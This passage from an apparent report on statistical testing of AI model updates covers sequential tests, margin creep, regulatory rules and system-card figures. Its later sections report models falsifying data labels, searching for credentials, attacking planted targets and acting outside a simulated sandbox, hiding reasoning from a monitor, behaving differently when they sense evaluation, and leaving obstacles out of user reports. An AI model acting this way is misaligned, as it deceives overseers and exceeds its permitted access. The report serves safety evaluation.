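If the versions are equally safe, the chance that $E$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the candidate produces exactly twice as many harms as the predecessor, $E$ first reaches 20 when the counts are 60 and 30. At 100,000 conversations per version each day, that would take 30 days, compared with 11 for Wald's test, which is designed to detect an increase of a specified size. With counts of 60 and 30, the confidence sequence for the rate ratio runs from 1.0 to 4.2, while an ordinary 95% interval would run from 1.3 to 3.1.

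Lindon and Kallus (2024) extended the approach in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*. Their method gives confidence sequences for each version's total and for the difference between the totals, even when the rates vary over time. They applied it to an update of a streaming company's Android app that contained a bug that made playback crash. Calls to customer support rose sharply in the group with the new version, and the method detected the difference almost immediately.

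In one case described by Lindon and colleagues, Netflix's test detected a drop in successful playbacks in 11 seconds. In another, it took 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. The company's earlier tests would have taken at least 30 minutes. But these events are common on such a large service, and Lindon and colleagues note that tests take longer when events arrive slowly, as they do for a rarely used device.

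A developer can also use confidence sequences for a non-inferiority claim, but they require more data. If the two versions cause equal numbers of harms, an ordinary 95% interval needs 47 harms per version to exclude a ratio of 1.5, while the confidence sequence based on this test needs 137. It is usually better to monitor continuously for harm and run one non-inferiority test at a planned end point. Stopping early for harm can only make a bad candidate less likely to pass, so the final test needs no correction for the monitoring.

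### Harms that arrive late or go unreported

The calculations so far assume that the developer learns of each harm immediately. If confirmation takes two weeks instead, a candidate with double the harm rate causes another 28 harms during the wait at 100,000 conversations a day, and another 2,800 at 10 million a day. The main reason to expand a release slowly is to limit how many more people the candidate can harm during this wait. Detection still requires the same number of confirmed harms, however small the release.

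Delays also bias before-and-after comparisons. Suppose half the harms take more than a month to discover. A month-old candidate will have less than half its harms on record, while the predecessor's record will be nearly complete, so the candidate could cause twice as much harm and look no worse. Comparing randomised groups over the same dates removes this bias, as long as the delay is the same for both versions. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) addresses the harder case in which users also join the test at different times.

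Corrections to past data can also affect the risk of a false alarm. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that adding late-discovered events to the current count doesn't increase this risk. The risk increases when researchers count an event and later remove it, such as when a grader flags a conversation as harmful and a human reviewer then clears it. The developer can raise the alarm threshold to allow for these removals, or wait for the review before counting a harm.

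If users report only a fifth of harms, detection takes five times as long. In the running example that is about 25 days, and by then the candidate has caused about 50 harms. Looking for harms directly is faster, but someone has to decide which conversations people check.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) address this shortage of human labels for medical prediction models. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release. They propose first checking whether the incoming data have changed, which often needs no labels, and testing performance only if they have. To save labels, developers can choose the most informative cases for experts to check, or use an earlier outcome as a surrogate, such as readmission to hospital within 30 days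 instead of 90.

If all the assistant's harms occur in the 1% of conversations about medication, reviewers could read 1,000 conversations a day instead of 100,000 and still detect a doubling in about five days. They would also need to read some conversations on other topics, in case the candidate had introduced a new kind of harm.

Dolin and colleagues' procedure is better suited to monitoring an unchanged model than to testing an update. An update can make an assistant more dangerous even when users ask the same questions, so a developer should test the candidate's harm rate whether or not the inputs have changed. Their performance test also takes as its null hypothesis that any decline is within the permitted margin. With few labels, it will often fail to detect a larger decline, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence of non-inferiority. They leave generative models for future work,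 partly because the same input can produce different outputs.

### Rollback rules and the ethics of testing on users

The developer should decide before the release what would make it roll back to the old version. For the assistant, a reasonable rule would be to roll back if the sequential test raises an alarm and to pause for investigation after any death. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should be able to order a rollback, because the team that built the candidate will be tempted to explain away early harms.

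A rollback works only if the old version is still ready to run, and it can't undo a bank transfer that the new version has already sent. It may also bring back faults that the update had fixed. If the developer repairs the candidate, the repaired version needs its own test, because the same problem can return after a fix, as happened with Waymo's closed-lane incidents.

Users in a canary release take part in an experiment, often without knowing it. The best defence of this practice is that the usual alternative, giving everyone the new version at once, exposes more people and makes any harm harder to detect. That argument doesn't justify testing a candidate the developer already suspects is more dangerous. The first users bear a risk mainly for the benefit of later ones, so the developer should have good evidence of the candidate's safety from replay and other tests before exposing anyone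 to it.

Leaving vulnerable users out of the first group protects them at that stage, but the results then provide little evidence of how the candidate will affect them. So it seems safest to add them later, with closer monitoring.

Users should also know when their version has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe how people may not understand why an AI system gives a different output for the same input after an update. A staged release can cause this problem twice for the same person, once when the new version arrives and again if the developer withdraws it.

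### How small losses accumulate

Even if every release passes its test, the system can become much more dangerous over time. If five updates each raise the harm rate by a permitted 20%, the final rate is $1.2^5 = 2.49$ times the original. With a margin of 1.5, which permits increases of up to 50%, five updates could bring the rate close to 7.6 times the original. Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*, and this report uses the term *margin creep*.

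Creep can occur even when every test result is correct. In the running example, with a margin of 1.5 and 96 expected harms from the predecessor, a candidate that is truly 20% worse passes about 36% of the time, and passing it is correct because it is within the margin. A developer that kept proposing such candidates would need about 14 attempts to get five approved.

Regulators of medical AI must decide how much a system can change after approval. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* explains that letting a system evolve may expose patients to risks that arise after approval, while locking it limits the benefits of learning from new data. As a possible compromise, the regulator could approve a rule for accepting updates and let the company apply it.

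Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, used simulations to compare six such rules for diagnostic software. An acceptable update could lose at most 5 percentage points of sensitivity or specificity, measured here on sick and healthy patients respectively, and had to improve at least one of them. The six policies were:

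- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Fixed** keeps the original model and approves no updates.
- **Reset** compares each update with the most recently approved model.
- **Baseline** compares each update with the original model.
- **BAC** (bad approval count) compares each update with every model approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period.
- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios) does the same but allows more risk after the software has demonstrably improved.

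In the first simulation, each proposed model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measures swapped roles with each proposal, so both gradually fell. In the second, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The results below are from the preprint (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019). A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model, and the table gives the highest average number of bad approvals within a window of 15 time steps.

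| Policy | Gradual decline: bad approvals | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

Reset, the way most people would naturally compare software versions, allowed margin creep. Sensitivity fell by about 7 points even though each approved model had passed a test against the one before. Baseline prevented this creep but failed when the models had first improved, because an update could lose those gains and still be acceptable compared with the original. Only BAC and BABR avoided bad approvals in both simulations while still approving useful updates. Blind did worst, ending with a useless model in the first simulation and making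 15 bad approvals in the second.

In a simulation where every proposed update was a large improvement, stricter control delayed approval. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 79.0% with Blind, 77.1% with Reset and 75.3% with BAC. All three had approved models with a sensitivity of about 80% by the end, so patients lost some benefit while waiting for the better models to be approved.

BAC and BABR assume that the ranking of models stays roughly the same over time. When Feng and colleagues varied which model was better from period to period, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), develops policies for changing populations because the earlier guarantees don't hold for them.

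### Preventing margin creep when harms are rare

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, developers usually received hundreds of labelled cases at each step, and errors were common enough to measure. The same principles can be used for rare harms, but each comparison takes much longer. The times below assume a million conversations a day, a predecessor harm rate of 1 in 100,000, equally safe versions and 80% power for each comparison.

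| Rule for each of five updates | Expected harms per version | Time for one update |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last version, margin 1.5 | 96 | 19 days |
| The same, with the 2.5% error rate shared among five tests | 142 | 28 days |
| Compare with every earlier version, margin 1.5 | 96 | 58 days by the fifth update |
| Share a total margin of 1.5 equally among five updates | 2,387 | 16 months |

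Sharing the error rate across tests takes fairly little extra testing, and it matters when a developer makes many attempts. If a developer tests 20 different candidates that are all exactly at the margin, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes at the usual 2.5% level. But this correction doesn't stop creep, because it limits only the number of approved updates whose losses exceed the margin, and smaller losses can still add up.

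A total margin stops creep. If the total margin is 1.5 and the first update has an upper bound of 1.2, then $1.5/1.2 = 1.25$ is left for all later updates. The drawback is that dividing 1.5 equally among five updates gives each a margin of only 1.084, and testing that margin requires 25 times as many harms as testing a margin of 1.5.

Comparing each candidate directly with the original requires only the usual 96 harms from each, but the original has to stay in use. Its old records aren't a safe substitute if users or harm detection have changed. Keeping some users on the original denies them later improvements, including safety fixes. Replaying recent conversations through the original would avoid this problem, but replay has its own limits.

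The best compromise is probably to compare each candidate with the safest version so far and keep the total margin at 1.5. The developer would replace that reference only after showing that a newer version was safer. This borrows BABR's idea of a benchmark and prevents later updates from undoing proven gains. The reference would seldom change for rare harms, because showing that a new version is safer takes about 4.9 million conversations per version if it halves the harm rate, and about 35 million if it cuts the rate by 20%.

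All these rules also require fresh test data. If engineers study the failures in one set of conversations and train the next candidate to avoid them, its score on that set will improve more than its safety in real use. Feng and colleagues therefore test each model only on data collected after the developer proposed it. Measuring a rare harm takes many conversations, and this method requires new ones for every release, so a developer that uses it has to release less often or accept a weaker claim about safety.

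Even BAC can't guarantee safety indefinitely. If its limit on bad approvals covered all time, the policy would gradually use up its permitted risk and could no longer approve anything, so Feng and colleagues apply the limit to a moving window. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle updates in between.

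## Reviewing a claim: what rules require and what developers publish

Regulators of trains, medical devices and driverless cars already have rules for judging whether a new or changed system is safe enough. The general standards in these rules are written in words, so a reviewer who wants to use data to check whether a system meets one still has to choose a margin.

| Rule | What the system is compared with | Statistical margin |
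|---|---|---|
| French GAME principle for guided transport | An existing system | None in the principle |
| US section 510(k) for medical devices | A device already on the market | None in the general test |
| FDA change control plans for AI-enabled devices | Criteria in the company's own plan | Depends on the plan |
| UN Regulation No. 185 for automated vehicles | A competent human driver, and freedom from "unreasonable risk" | None in the general standard |
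| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers | None in the general standard |

### How the rules work

GAME stands for *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent". STRMTG, the French agency for guided transport, explains how to apply it to urban systems and secondary railways in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), and to automated road transport in *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025). "Globally" means overall, so fewer minor accidents could offset more deaths unless the reviewer asks for separate figures for each.

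Some systems have no suitable comparison. STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* covers innovative equipment that has neither an applicable standard nor an acceptable reference system. An assistant newly able to send bank transfers also lacks a suitable comparison, so it needs an absolute limit.

Section 510(k) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a company sell a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The predicate can be another company's product, so an update could in principle match a rival's older device and still be worse than the version it replaces.

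A company that significantly changes its device generally needs a new submission to the FDA. It can avoid this with a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each.

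The plan is a good place to set a margin, because the company writes it before seeing any results. Such a plan works best for narrow changes, such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new machine. For a new general-purpose model, nobody can list all the changes in advance. A plan that compares each version only with the one before it would also allow margin creep.

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated vehicles in June 2026. According to UN News (2026), an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, and its manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring performance after release. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft specified a "competent and careful" driver. The UK's Act uses the same two adjectives.

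That is a higher standard than the average driver, but a reviewer can't calculate a ratio without estimating how often such drivers crash. Comparing a system with human drivers also does little to prevent an update from making it less safe. As Waymo's figures showed, a very safe fleet could become many times more dangerous and still be safer than human drivers.

### Recalculating a published comparison

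AI developers publish the results of their safety tests in *system cards*. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the raw counts behind its claim of 53% fewer serious misaligned actions. Over the same 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio is $34/73 = 0.47$, and the standard error of its logarithm is

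$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{34}+\frac{1}{73}} \approx 0.21.$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.31 to 0.70. Its upper end is far below a margin of 1.5, and even below 1, so on these tasks the monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol by more than chance would explain. (A paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval, but it requires the number of tasks on which both models received a flag.)

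Clustering, where several flags come from one employee or project, is unlikely to change this conclusion. The design effect would have to reach about 3.5 for the interval to include 1, and about 8 for it to include 1.5.

The monitor is a bigger concern, because it relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. If the monitor is only 70% as likely to catch a serious action by Astra as one by Sol, the upper bound on the true ratio rises to 1. At 47%, it rises to 1.5. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded all tasks where either model showed this awareness, the reduction was 57%, which is somewhat reassuring.

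Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, this puts an upper limit of about 5.5 per 100,000 tasks on each model's rate of such flags, but it gives no useful information about the ratio between the two rates.

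OpenAI fairly describes the simulation as an additional signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside users. The result is good evidence for a claim about flagged actions in OpenAI's own coding work, but a reviewer should reject it as evidence about serious harm in general.

The card also reports a much larger difference that is weaker evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Apollo had little time for testing and Astra often mentioned that it was being evaluated.

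### "Similar", "on par" and "not significant"

Other comparisons in these documents are harder to check. For tests that combine text and images, OpenAI writes that Astra generally improved on Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". This doesn't show that Astra is no worse on hate. Suppose each model answered 500 prompts and failures rose from 5 to 8. The increase would not be significant, but the interval for the ratio would run from 0.5 to 4.9. OpenAI also writes that Astra performed "on par with or better than" Sol across its safety evaluations, but "on par" can include a small loss.

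Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8". The announcement refers readers to a chart and a full set of tests, but a reviewer still needs to know how large a difference counts as similar.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model's alignment risk with that of Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and finds "no new concerning alignment properties". A known kind of misbehaviour could become twice as frequent without contradicting that finding. Opus 5 is an upgrade to Opus 4.8, so a reader who wants to compare those two models has to combine a finding of "similar" with one of "no new", and there could be a small loss at each step.

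OpenAI's next update shows why a summary needs to list the exceptions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the two GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports to users. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores can mean alignment has fallen behind, because as models improve, the tests become more misleading and the challenge grows.

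### Joining evidence in a safety case

No single test can show that serious harms have not become more common, so a developer has to combine several in a safety case. A reviewer can start by checking whether the parts of that case together support the claim.

In the running example, suppose that replay shows the candidate causes at most 1.2 harms per 100,000 conversations through familiar kinds of use, and a limited release shows that new kinds of use add at most 0.2. The total is then at most 1.4, within the margin. If each bound has 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95% confidence, even if their errors are related. Establishing the bound of 0.2 alone would take about 1.8 million conversations with no harm from new kinds of use.

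The argument also depends on assumptions that the bounds don't account for. The replay has to match the live product, the grader has to catch both versions' harms equally well, and the first users have to resemble later ones. If the reviewer is 95% confident in each of these three assumptions and in the calculated total, the four 5% doubts could add up to 20%, so confidence in the whole argument could be as low as 80%.

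When several tests address the same question, developers may be tempted to multiply their error rates. Suppose that a dangerous candidate has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all three is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. But suppose all three use the same grader, and there is a 10% chance that this grader can't recognise the candidate's new kind of harm. In that case the candidate passes everything, so its chance of passing all three is really

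$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^3 \approx 10.7\%.$$

Further tests with the same grader cannot bring this below 10%. An audit that reduces the doubt about the grader to 1% lowers it to 1.8%, so at this point the audit helps far more than another test.

Tests by different organisations are less likely to share a blind spot than tests by one organisation. OpenAI planted tempting targets in some very hard hacking exercises to see whether models would attack them instead of solving the assigned problem. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute built its own simulated exercises, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that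 the setting might be simulated, so these rates may not match its behaviour in real use. But they confirm OpenAI's warning that finding no attacks in one test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Most of the problems in this section would be visible to a reviewer who had six things:

1. The margin, the date the developer set it, and the number of extra harms it permits at the expected level of use.
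2. The raw counts for each version at each level of severity. "53% fewer" describes 34 flags against 73, but it also describes 7 against 15, for which the interval would run from 0.19 to 1.14.
3. The exposure and exact configuration of each version. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.
4. A grader audit for each version, based on harmful responses that people have confirmed independently.
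5. Every test the developer ran, including failures and repeats. If a developer runs five tests with 96 expected harms in each and reports only the best, an equally safe candidate will look about 12% safer on average.
6. A statement of which users, tasks, tools and kinds of harm the tests left out, with an upper bound for any harm that never occurred.

Selective reporting is a practical concern. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer on OpenAI's launch post that the scores "are the maximum at any effort", meaning how much reasoning the model does. Maximum scores show customers what the model can do at its best, but a reviewer assessing harm needs the rate at the settings people actually use. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

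The reviewer must also check that the tested version is the one people will receive. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of how the model handles requests for help in evading biological screening. An early variant rarely refused when the separate safety classifiers were turned off, unlike earlier models tested in this way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the early variant's weakness.

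### Cost, privacy and delay

Developers can reasonably object that these requirements are burdensome. At the running example's harm rate, a company with a million conversations a day can test a margin of 1.5 in 19 days, but one with 10,000 a day would need more than five years. A uniform rule would therefore protect the largest companies from competition. However, the smaller company also exposes far fewer people to harm. If its new version doubled the harm rate, it would cause about one extra harm every ten days. A regulator could accept weaker evidence from it at first and ask for more as its use grew.

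Developers have good reason to withhold conversations for privacy and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards for security, but neither reason justifies withholding total counts, margins or graders' error rates. If a count is so small that it might identify someone, the developer can show it to a regulator in confidence. Outside testers can also do useful work without users' data, as SecureBio did.

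The objection about delay is more serious, because holding back a safer system causes harm too. If Astra's 53% reduction is real, leaving another 54,218 tasks with Sol would mean about 39 more serious flagged actions. In the running example of a million conversations a day, halving the harm rate would prevent 5 harms a day, and doubling it would add 10. If a candidate has an 80% chance of halving the rate and a 20% chance of doubling it, releasing it to everyone would prevent 2 harms a day on average, so insisting on proof first would do more harm than good.

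A randomised release avoids much of this conflict. Giving the candidate half the traffic immediately provides half the expected benefit, and a sequential test would detect a doubling of the harm rate in about two days. If the candidate is twice as safe, a non-inferiority test needs only about four days of traffic. But for a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the same test would take more than a year, so the decision has to rest mainly on other evidence.

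The benefits may also differ in kind, such as better medical advice for people who can't see a doctor. A regulator can take these into account, but the developer should have to estimate how many people the new version will help, since a higher benchmark score doesn't show that. The case for releasing quickly is strongest when an update fixes a known dangerous fault. Waiting for 96 more harms before releasing a fix makes little sense, so the developer should release it after basic checks and then test whether the fault is gone.
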